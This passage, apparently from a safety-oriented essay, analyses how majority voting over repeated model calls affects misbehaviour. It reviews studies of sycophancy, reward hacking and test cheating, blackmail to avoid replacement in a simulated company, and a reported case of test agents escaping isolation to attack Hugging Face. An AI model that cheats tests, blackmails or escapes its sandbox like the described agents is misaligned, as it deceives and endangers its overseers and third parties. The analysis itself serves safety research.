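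Buchan counted a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed more than 60% of the time with both opposite opinions. Seven topics qualified, most of them matters of taste, and on these the model agreed in 93% of its answers. Agreement with the same opinions fell to 5% when Buchan presented them without the friend, and to 2% when the model was cast as an expert assessing a user's claim.

| Wording | Single answer | 3 votes (calculated) | 5 votes (calculated) |
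|---|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 0.93 | 0.986 | 0.997 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Expert | 0.02 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The calculation assumes that all prompts in a group have the same rate. This matters little for the casual wording, because every opinion in that group meets the 60% threshold and so has a rate above one half, which means a vote would raise agreement with all of them. With the neutral wording, at most one of the 14 opinions could have a rate above one half, because two would push the average over 5%.

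The neutral prompt also dropped the words "I think", so the model no longer had a user's opinion to agree with. That can't fully explain why agreement fell, because the expert prompt did attribute the opinion to a user and produced even less agreement.

Even when prompted to act as a casual friend, the model agreed with plainly false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time. For the same model and style of prompt, a majority vote would therefore make agreement about cats and dogs nearly certain and nearly eliminate agreement that the Earth is flat.

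Some evidence suggests why repeated calls would all defer to a user. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, followed a user's opinion through the layers, or successive stages of computation, of three small models. The opinion affected the processing of the last token of the prompt several layers before the model retrieved an answer, and it biased that retrieval. This happens before the software makes its first random choice, so every call in a vote starts with the same bias towards the user's answer. A model that reasons at length can still move away from that answer afterwards.

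A sycophantic majority is also hard to detect by looking for disagreement. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a baseline method that repeats a prompt containing the user's view and treats low agreement among the answers as a sign of sycophancy. This may catch a model that gives in to the user's view inconsistently, but one that gives in 93% of the time would look stable, and voting would make it look even more stable.

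### Repeated sampling as a remedy for sycophancy

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) comes closest to a test of voting on sycophancy. It gave ten models 504 plausible but false statements to prove, made by altering problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. An answer counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and tried to prove the statement. The average rate ran from 29.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. With a majority vote over very many answers to each problem, GPT-5's rate could end anywhere from 0% to 58%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 40% to 100%, depending on how the sycophantic answers are spread across the problems.

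Some of this sycophancy is probably error. A model with no tendency to please may still accept a false theorem because it cannot see the flaw. On problems that ask for a proof, GPT-5 was sycophantic 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% of the time when it could not. The cause does not affect the outcome of a vote, and a sycophantic majority is more likely on harder problems.

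Petrov and colleagues then had two Qwen3 models write four answers to each problem, and each model judged a knockout tournament between its own answers. Sycophancy fell by 5.4 percentage points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger. Unlike a majority vote, this method can select an answer that appears only once among the four, but the judge often picked a sycophantic answer when an honest one was available. The team also drew 16 answers and kept the one with the highest or the lowest reported confidence. Only one version helped noticeably, lowering the larger model's sycophancy rate by 6.4 points.

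The tournament also shows roughly how sycophancy rates vary between problems. Repeated self-checking, a separate method, lowered the smaller model's rate to 43.1%, which Petrov and colleagues describe as nearly matching perfect selection among four answers. Perfect selection fails only when all four answers are sycophantic, so this must have happened on about four problems in ten. It would have happened on only about one in ten if the model's average rate of 55.6% had applied to every problem. The model must therefore give in consistently on many problems and resist fairly consistently on others.

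Based on both the average and this estimate, the smaller model's sycophancy rate after a very large vote would be between about 38% and 73%. The average alone gives a range of 11% to 100%. So a vote might reduce sycophancy somewhat or increase it, but the chosen answer would still be sycophantic on more than a third of the problems.

Changing the prompt had a larger effect for some models. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check whether the statement was true before proving it lowered its rate by 34.1 points. Watts and Sokol's checkers, which never saw the user's insistence, had a similar advantage. A change like this can bring the rate on a prompt below one half, and voting would then help.

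A system could also vote only on the prompts where voting helps. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the possible gain on mathematics problems, using very small models and five votes. A perfect rule for deciding when to vote reached 109% to 174% of the accuracy of always voting, with less than a third of the computation. This is an upper bound, because the rule requires knowing in advance whether the vote will help. For misbehaviour, the designer would need to know whether the model misbehaves more than half the time on each prompt.

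### Cheating on impossible programming tasks

Reward hacking is easiest to measure when honest success is impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the automatic tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In some versions they altered one expected result, and in others they added a second test that contradicted the first. They told the models to follow the description, so a model could pass all the tests only by cheating.

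There were 103 short algorithm problems and 349 tasks in real software projects, each in both versions. The models could submit up to ten times per task and saw which tests had failed. The rates are averages across tasks, and GPT-5's rates cover almost the full range.

| GPT-5's tasks and instructions | Average cheating rate | Rate after a very large vote (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, contradictory tests, loose instructions | 92% | 84–100% |
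| Short problems, contradictory tests, strict instructions | 1% | 0–2% |
| Short problems, one altered result, strict instructions | 2.9% | 0–6% |
| Real software, one altered result, strict instructions | 76% | 52–100% |
| Real software, contradictory tests, strict instructions | 54% | 8–100% |
| The same, with the option to stop and ask for a human | 9% | 0–18% |

The first two rows cover the same problems. The loose instructions told GPT-5 to implement the function and not to modify the tests. The strict ones also told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to write code just to pass that test. The averages imply that cheating is the majority behaviour, and so would win a vote, on at least five sixths of the problems with the loose instructions but on hardly any with the strict ones.

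Stricter wording did not work as well in every test. On the same short problems, it cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 from above 85% to 33%. At that average, o3 could still cheat in most of its answers on up to two thirds of the problems. For Claude Opus 4.1 on real software, the stricter prompt lowered the rate only from 55% to 50%. With an average of 50%, voting could raise the cheating rate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

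Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on difficult tasks but found more on tasks whose original versions were easy. This is the opposite of what happened with the false theorems. One possible reason is that a model needs to understand a program fairly well to cheat on its tests.

It is hard to take a majority vote over programs because they are hard to match, so a common alternative is to write several and keep one that passes the tests. On an impossible task, only programs that cheat can pass, so this method selects for cheating. If GPT-5 cheated at the 2.9% rate on every task, a set of 25 attempts would include at least one cheat about 52% of the time, and the system would choose it. At such a low rate, a majority vote on whether to follow the description or the test would be far safer.

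### Reward hacking when the same task is repeated

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported some of the clearest within-situation rates in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies an average of at least 30%.

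METR found this cheating in three families of RE-Bench tasks. On one task, o3 eventually cheated in every run, so a vote between those runs would always return a cheat, as a single run does. On HCAST, the low average rate of cheating means it could be the majority behaviour on at most 1.4% of the tasks, weighted by how often METR ran each one. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, though the tasks may also have been harder.

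METR then chose one RE-Bench task and ran it 20 times with each of four additions to the prompt. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, had almost no effect, and most runs still began with a plan to cheat. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, 14 of the 20 runs did so. At a true rate of 70%, a majority vote over five answers would choose cheating about 84% of the time, and a vote over 25 about 98%. But with 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, so it is not quite certain that cheating is the majority behaviour even here.

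When METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked whether the plan respected the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. A majority vote on that question would have rejected the plan, even where a vote on what to do next would have adopted a similar one. This would not work on every task, because on some tasks o3 reliably defended its cheating as what the user wanted.

These rates come from models released in 2025. Later training may have changed how often models cheat and on which tasks, so the numbers are a poor guide to a system built on a current model. They still show that one model's cheating rate can be near 0% on some tasks and 100% on others.

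### Blackmail in a simulated company

Researchers have measured power-seeking less often, and the best-known measurements come from scenarios designed to provoke it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. A model that threatened to expose the affair was acting to keep its position.

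Anthropic ran each model 100 times, so the results show how often each one chose blackmail in the same situation. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. If five answers were put to a majority vote on whether to send the threat, the calculated rate would rise from 80% to about 94%, and from 96% to 99.9%. A company that added voting to such an assistant as a precaution would therefore have made blackmail more likely.

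These results come from old models in a scenario where Anthropic deliberately left them few other ways to avoid being replaced. The high rates show that power-seeking can be a majority behaviour, but not that it often is in ordinary work.

### The 700 agents that joined an attack

A case from July 2026 looks at first like a majority of one model's agents choosing to misbehave. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of them accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The numbers come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

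Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%, but this is neither the model's rate of joining attacks in any one situation nor its average rate across a fixed set of independent tests. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 1,200 were those that found the messages, often while looking for a way to cheat. They had different tasks, arrived at different times and read different messages.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour was power-seeking. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were classified as seeking information about how the test was scored or access to the scorer, and 66 as having a broader interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials. The categories overlap, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. Most of the agents seem to have sought access to other systems to get a better score.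 Because all 100 agents had already joined, the figure of 66 cannot be used to estimate how often agents seek power in the first place.

Each agent could act on its own decision, so a minority started the attack without a vote. Early on, about 20% of the agents active on the message board were taking part. A majority vote over 25 independent calls, each with a 20% chance of favouring the attack, would have approved it less than once in a thousand times.

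The agents also influenced each other. After one reported a success and another confirmed it, participation rose from about 20% to over 90%. Voting would have pushed a rate of 20% towards zero, but communication raised the underlying rate above one half.

Several things could explain the rise. The shared success made the attack look more useful, which would have changed the decision even for an agent that gave no weight to the others' interests. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 25 had received a direct assignment or were following a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers as a reason. One researcher told METR that the agents had previously been trained to collaborate, which might have led them to treat messages from others as instructions.

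Related effects appear in more ordinary settings. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) discusses experiments in which model agents debated a question and switched from correct answers to wrong ones under pressure from the others, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Sycophancy towards other agents can therefore create a majority that would not have formed if each agent had answered separately.

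METR also describes an agent that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another that limited what it would do because of the risk of harm. If the agents had voted, each refusal would have counted against the attack, and enough refusals would have stopped it. Because the agents could act separately, the refusal ended only that agent's own participation.

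## Whether an agent can vote on its actions during a long task

Actions are harder to vote on than answers. Software can collect a hundred answers and count them before anyone acts on one, but an assistant cannot unsend an email. The model may also write the same action as different commands in different calls, which makes votes harder to count. Each action also changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one. If these difficulties rule out voting during long tasks, sharpening matters much less for agents than for systems that answer questions.

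### Actions that cannot be undone

Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers to exam questions removes variance, but they call this "impractical for action loops in the world" because an agent usually can't reset the world to an earlier state. They add that variance tends to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that irreversible actions often make correction impossible.

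Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, raise a good objection to running a whole task several times and comparing the results. An agent working on someone's computer has only that one computer, so it can't try the task eight times on eight identical machines.

Whole runs are easy to repeat when the agent only reads information, but voting on their results may still help little. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, agents answered questions by searching a fixed set of documents. Ten runs on the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. Voting on the final answers hardly helped, which the paper attributes to early wrong actions that commit a run to a wrong answer. About 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it followed nearly the same path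 every time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which gained the most from voting, the figure was 25%.

An agent can also vote before it acts. The software collects several proposals for the next action and carries out only one, so it never has to reset anything. Bhandari and colleagues tested a version in which a second model chooses from four or eight proposals at every turn. This raised accuracy by 5–10% on long tasks in a computer terminal. The second model was more capable than the first, so some of the gain may come from its better judgement.

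Choosing in this way differs from counting because the selector's own tendency affects misbehaviour more than which proposal is the most common. A selector that prefers cheating needs only one proposal that cheats, as with programs chosen for passing impossible tests. A selector that always avoids cheating would fail only if every proposal cheated. With eight proposals, that happens less than 2% of the time, even if a single call cheats 60% of the time.

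### Counting votes on each action

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested a true majority vote on actions in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*. Their agent used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to operate websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. At each step they sampled up to 20 proposed actions, used another model call to group those with the same meaning, and carried out the most common one. They ran this on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks of about 8 to 12 steps each, and on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks of about 17 steps each on real websites.

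| Proposals per step | Success on WebArena-Lite | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Voting helped a little on the shorter tasks but hurt performance on the longer ones, where generating 20 proposals per step also used about 21 times as many tokens as generating one. Lee and colleagues ran each setting on Online-Mind2Web only once, but the success rate fell with every increase in the number of votes.

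They think the likely cause is vote splitting, as when the objections to the café's plan counted as separate answers. The grouping step may have failed to match different wordings of the right action. Or the wrong action may really have been the most common one at some important steps. The results don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a better action was often available. When another call to the same model replaced the vote and chose among five proposals, success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 20.2% to 27.4%.

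This extra call sometimes overruled a correct proposal that nearly all the other calls supported. Lee and colleagues therefore designed a system that uses it only when the votes are split. This improved success in their tests, but it would be an incomplete safeguard against misbehaviour. If 95% of calls propose the same unwanted action, the votes are not split, so the system carries out the action without making the extra call.

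### Choosing a step without knowing the plan

Christiano saw a further difficulty when he proposed reliability amplification. His scheme works for a single decision, but a series of decisions usually follows a plan. Suppose three agents are organising a company's move to a new office. The first proposes ending the current lease now, because it intends to put the staff in temporary rooms for a month. The second wants to sign a new lease first, and the third wants to sell the furniture. The group votes to end the current lease.

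The group has now committed to a plan that only the first agent knows. If that agent fails at the next step, the other two can't take over, because they don't know about the temporary rooms. All three agents may have behaved well so far, but the group depends on the first agent as much as if there had been no vote.

Christiano answered that the agents would have to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. He would also accept a plan shared by two agents, if the third could judge between them when one failed. Sharing a plan is easier for language models than for the agents he imagined. A composite agent can write its plan into a file and include the file in every prompt. All the calls use the same model, so any of them can continue the plan.

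A shared plan can spread misbehaviour across a task. Suppose an office assistant begins each job by writing a plan with a single call, and 20% of these plans include keeping any permissions it receives. If the plan includes this, a single call keeps a given permission 80% of the time. Otherwise, it does so 10% of the time.

| Where the assistant votes | Permissions kept overall | What happens in a typical job |
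|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 24% | It keeps some and returns others |
| On each action (25 votes) | 20% | It keeps nearly all in one job out of five and almost none in the rest |
| On the plan, then on each action (25 votes each) | under 0.1% | It keeps almost none |

Voting only on the actions turns a chance mistake in the plan into consistent misbehaviour for the rest of the job. Voting on the plan as well removes the problem in this example, because most plans are good and the calculation assumes that software can tell good plans from bad ones. If 80% of plans were bad, voting on both would make the assistant keep nearly everything in nearly every job.

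### A million moves without an error

The best evidence that voting can work over a very long task comes from MAKER, which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

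MAKER uses a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The call returns the next move and the resulting position. The software collects answers until one has $k$ more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next step. Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini with $k = 3$, and the system completed the puzzle without error.

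To see why a small lead can be enough, suppose that there are only two possible answers and that a single call gives the right one with probability $p$. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by $k$, and swap every vote. The result is an equally long sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by $k$. The two sequences differ in probability only because the first has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones and the second has $k$ more wrong votes than right ones. Their probabilities are therefore in the ratio $p^k$ to $(1-p)^k$. Since one side must eventually win, the right answer wins with probability

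$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $k = 3$, this is 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or about 77%. With $p = 0.9$ it is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001), or about 99.9%.

| Share of single calls that are right | Lead of 1 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 5 | Lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.229 | 0.116 | 0.017 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.771 | 0.884 | 0.983 |
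| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

Even 99.9% accuracy per move is far too low for a million moves. At $p = 0.9$, a lead of three votes would still leave about 1,400 mistakes, while a lead of eight would give about a 98% chance of making none. At $p = 0.6$, a similar chance would require a lead of 42 and an average of about 210 votes per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a low success rate at each step raises the number of votes per move much more than the length of the task does.

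GPT-4.1-mini did much better, with an error rate of about one in a thousand, apart from a few unusually long responses. If every move had exactly that error rate, making one call per move would have almost no chance of finishing the puzzle. Voting until one answer led by two votes would succeed about 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would succeed about 99.9% of the time.

MAKER avoids both difficulties that Hägele and colleagues and Christiano describe. No disk moves until the vote is over, and every call receives the whole strategy, so no call has a private plan. But the experiment tests only whether the calls can carry out a plan that people gave them. Meyerson and colleagues expect coming up with a plan to be harder to vote on. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, calls also voted on how to divide the problem. The system solved every problem with five-digit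 numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, but multiplication still has a single right answer that software can match.

### When the wrong step is the likelier one

Meyerson and colleagues say their method requires that, at every step, a correct answer is likely and no incorrect answer is more likely. By their formula, if 60% of calls choose a bad step, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects that step 77% of the time, rising to 98% with a lead of ten. One such step among a million would probably make the solution to the puzzle fail, however reliable the other steps were.

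The experiment came closest to this at step 10,241, which needed 18 votes when nearly all the others needed only a few. In some calls, the model misread which disk was on top of a stack and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The wrong answers in the published samples give the same move but record different positions after it, so the software counted them as different answers, which made it easier for the right answer to win. If the software had compared only the moves, it would have counted the wrong votes together.

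Meyerson and colleagues also found that the first two votes were both wrong more often than a uniform error rate would produce, which they call correlated errors. The simplest explanation is that some positions, such as step 10,241, have a much higher error rate than others. Meyerson's team reduced the problem by discarding responses that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. They also suggest rewording the prompt between calls.

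Discarding odd responses makes sense for a puzzle, but it could be dangerous in a task where a model might object, because a refusal or a long explanation of why a step seems wrong would fail the same checks. Suppose that a model refuses in ordinary prose in half of its calls, chooses a harmful action in the required format in 30%, and chooses a harmless one in 20%. The software discards the refusals, so the harmful action gets 60% of the counted votes. If voting continues until one action leads by ten votes, the harmful action wins about 98% of the time.

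Meyerson and colleagues expect their approach to make AI safer. A call that sees only one small step has little influence, people can check each step, and independent calls have less opportunity to work together against their users. These are real advantages, but calls to the same model can make the same bad choice without working together.

### Teams that divide the work

Most composite agents use extra calls to divide up the work rather than to vote. In the coding assistant Claude Code, for example, a lead agent can hand parts of a job to other agents that research, write and debug at the same time (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*). If each part goes to only one agent, there are no repeated answers to count.

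Dividing the work can still change how the system behaves. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks, using five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In each comparison, the team and the single agent used the same model.

Ten of the tasks asked for a business proposal in a situation where a real company had been accused of breaking the law. In one, a bank wanted to make more profit from loans. The other two were programming tasks. One was to recommend news articles that would attract many readers, from a collection in which false stories were more popular. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

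With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. A model graded the ethics of the business proposals from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also found the teams' proposals less ethical, though by a smaller margin.

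Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. When a manager agent divided a task, the agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethical questions that their instructions didn't mention. Single agents had to consider the whole proposal and always discussed its ethics. On the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams used only the predictions.

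The transcripts also show why colleagues failed to correct these omissions. In the business tasks, other agents ignored emails raising ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In one run of the news task, an agent built a fairly balanced ranking system and then approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible. These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the gap itself, but simply adding reviewers did not close it.

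This effect differs from sharpening. The single agents usually produced the more ethical proposals, so a vote over their work would probably have favoured an ethical proposal. The teams did worse because their agents received narrower prompts and because, when one agent refused, the others could carry on without it, whereas in a vote its refusal would count.

Dividing a task into parts and voting on each one could still make the system more likely to overlook an ethical problem. Suppose that a model overlooks the problem in 20% of its answers when it sees the whole task, but in 60% when it sees only the financial part. A designer who had measured only the first rate would expect voting to help. But if the system votes on each part separately, the majority of 101 votes on the financial part would overlook the problem about 98% of the time.

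The gap also depends on the model. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business proposals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task it stayed at 0.14, because single agents and teams improved equally. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini was worse at business in teams because it often failed to send emails in the right format. These results show that a team can behave worse than its members would alone, but not how often current teams do, because much stronger models have replaced all five.

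### Discussion before the vote

Some systems, such as Christiano's scheme, let the calls discuss a question before they vote. The votes are then no longer independent, because each call's input includes what other calls wrote.

*The Cost of Consensus* tested this with teams of ten copies of one small model. Each copy first answered a difficult question on its own. In each of two further rounds, every copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning, and could revise its own answer. The team's final answer was the most common one. For comparison, copies in other teams revised their answers the same number of times without seeing anyone else's. In the table, agreement is the share of copies that gave the most common answer.

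| Model and questions | Agreement without discussion | Agreement with discussion | Accuracy without discussion | Accuracy with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 73.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic subjects | 81.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 46.5% | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic subjects | 64.0% | 79.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
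| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, academic subjects | 84.1% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Discussion made the Qwen and Llama teams agree more without making them more accurate, though Llama's small losses in accuracy could be due to chance. On mathematics, discussion lowered both agreement and accuracy for the Ministral team, and copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading what the others wrote. Discussion used two to three times as many tokens as separate revision.

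The paper reports that copies adopted the group's previous most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. This figure closely tracks overall agreement, so it probably includes many copies that already held that answer. The comparison with teams that had no discussion is better evidence of conformity. In mathematics, reading two other answers affected Qwen nearly as much as reading nine. The paper also found that copies tended to follow the majority and gave extra weight to the first answer on their list, which came from the copy that had claimed the most confidence.

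Conformity weakens a vote's protection against rare misbehaviour. Suppose five calls must all approve an action, and each would wrongly approve it 10% of the time on its own. If they decide separately, all five wrongly approve it once in 100,000 cases. If four of them copy the first, all five wrongly approve it in one case out of ten, because the unanimous vote contains only one independent judgement.

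Copying can also limit the harm when calls misbehave more often than not. If one call misbehaves 60% of the time and the others all copy it, the group misbehaves 60% of the time, however many votes it counts. With 101 independent votes, it would misbehave 98% of the time. But if the calls follow whichever answer is leading, discussion can strengthen the majority before the vote. And if one call's message persuades the others, it can change how often each call misbehaves, as happened among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

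The experiment used only models with seven or eight billion parameters, all playing the same role. Stronger models may be better at defending a correct answer. A designer can avoid the problem by collecting the votes before showing any call another call's answer, though the calls then can't correct one another's mistakes.

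## Whether consistent behaviour amounts to a coherent goal

A system that takes enough votes gives nearly the same answer each time someone repeats a question. This repeatability is not enough to show that the system has a coherent goal. Researchers use "coherence" for at least three properties, and voting ensures only repeatability.

- Repeatability means giving the same answer when the same prompt comes again. An office assistant is repeatable if it keeps a certain permission every time someone reruns the same job.
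- Consistency between choices means that answers to different questions fit together. The assistant lacks it if it agrees that all unused permissions should go back, agrees that this one is unused, and keeps it anyway.
- A coherent goal is one aim that explains choices across different situations. The assistant may have one if it keeps permissions, copies passwords and avoids audits, all of which give it more access, and finds another way in when someone blocks the usual one.

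The software that counts the votes only compares answers to the same prompt. It never checks whether the winning answer is consistent with the system's answers to other prompts.

### The rock objection

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (February 2026), RobertM objected that a model can score as coherent on error-incoherence merely by repeating itself. He wrote that a rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, would count as extremely coherent.

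Two members of the paper's team replied. One, writing for the group, suggested calling the property "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning that separate samples make the same errors. The team had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether errors within a single transcript resemble each other.

The other, Sohl-Dickstein, agreed with RobertM about the broken model. He said the measure was undefined for the rock until someone specified what the rock was trained to do and which outcomes would be correct. He still thought it would be good news if a model's errors were mostly variance, because any unintended goal the model pursued would not be the same in every instance or over time.

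Voting removes part of that reassurance by making the system's choices more consistent. If 60% of calls favour an unintended goal in some situation, two single calls both favour it 36% of the time, while two separate 101-call votes both do so about 96% of the time. It is still unclear whether the system would favour that goal later, in a different situation.

A system can also have a clear aim without being repeatable. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is partly random. Suppose a poker program bluffs with a third of its weak hands, so that opponents can't tell whether a bet means a strong hand. If it decided each hand by a majority vote over 101 runs, it would be more repeatable but worse at winning, because it would almost never bluff and opponents could safely fold whenever it bet.

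### Majority answers that contradict each other

Suppose an office assistant may keep a permission only if the work will continue next week (P) and nobody else has the access to do it (Q). In each call, the model reads the same files and answers whether P is true, whether Q is true, and whether both are. The calls split evenly into three groups.

| Share of calls | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
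| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority of many calls | Yes | Yes | No |

Majority voting can produce contradictory answers even when no single call to the model contradicts itself. Suppose two thirds of calls accept P, two thirds accept Q, and two thirds reject "P and Q". A large vote on each question then accepts P and accepts Q but rejects "P and Q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma and usually illustrate it with judges deciding a case.

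The votes contradict each other whenever none of the three groups makes up more than half of the calls. At most one group can do so, which means that with $n$ calls the probability of a contradiction is

$$1 - 3\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{k}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{n-k}.$$

| | 1 call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 25 calls | 101 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers contradict each other | 0 | 0.222 | 0.370 | 0.875 | over 0.999 |
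| The assistant keeps the permission, voting on P and Q separately | 0.333 | 0.481 | 0.580 | 0.917 | over 0.999 |
| The assistant keeps the permission, voting on "P and Q" | 0.333 | 0.259 | 0.210 | 0.042 | under 0.001 |

More votes make the contradiction more certain. They also make the assistant's action depend almost entirely on which question the software votes on. If it votes on the two conditions separately, the assistant nearly always keeps a permission that it would keep in only a third of single calls. A designer who had measured that rate would expect voting to suppress the behaviour.

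The contradiction cannot arise if more than half of the calls give the same full set of answers, because that set then wins on every question. The software can also vote between full sets of answers, which always returns a set that some call gave. In this example the three sets are equally common, so chance would decide the winner however many calls the system made. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining judgements that meets a few natural conditions can avoid every such contradiction.

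### Preference cycles

Preferences can conflict in the same way. Suppose the assistant is choosing between three caterers, and ranks them ABC in a third of calls, BCA in another third, and CAB in the rest. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in two thirds of calls each. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also described this paradox.

If each call gives a full ranking and the software takes a majority on each pair, the results form a cycle whenever no single ranking comes from more than half of the calls. The probability of a cycle is therefore the same as that of the contradiction: 22% with three calls, 37% with five, 88% with 25 and over 99.9% with 101.

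Such a cycle can be expensive. Suppose the assistant has booked B, a change costs £50, and each call votes to switch whenever it ranks the new caterer higher, despite the fee. When A becomes available, the majority votes to switch to A. It votes to switch to C when C becomes available, and back to B when B has a free date again. The assistant has then spent £150 to return to its first booking. If a single call made each decision, the assistant would complete the cycle about 30% of the time. With a vote of 101 calls on each decision, it would do so about 99.9% of the time, so its behaviour would be almost perfectly repeatable but would serve no sensible aim.

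### How well models' choices fit together

Real models' choices may seldom form cycles. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and worked out how often each model preferred one outcome to another. They then fitted a formula in which each outcome $x$ has an average value $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$:

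$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The probability is above one half whenever $x$ has the higher average value. So if the formula describes a model's choices correctly, taking a majority vote over many answers for each pair makes the choices follow a single ranking, without cycles.

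The formula fitted larger models better. For the largest, the probability that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random between each pair. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value a little over 60% of the time.

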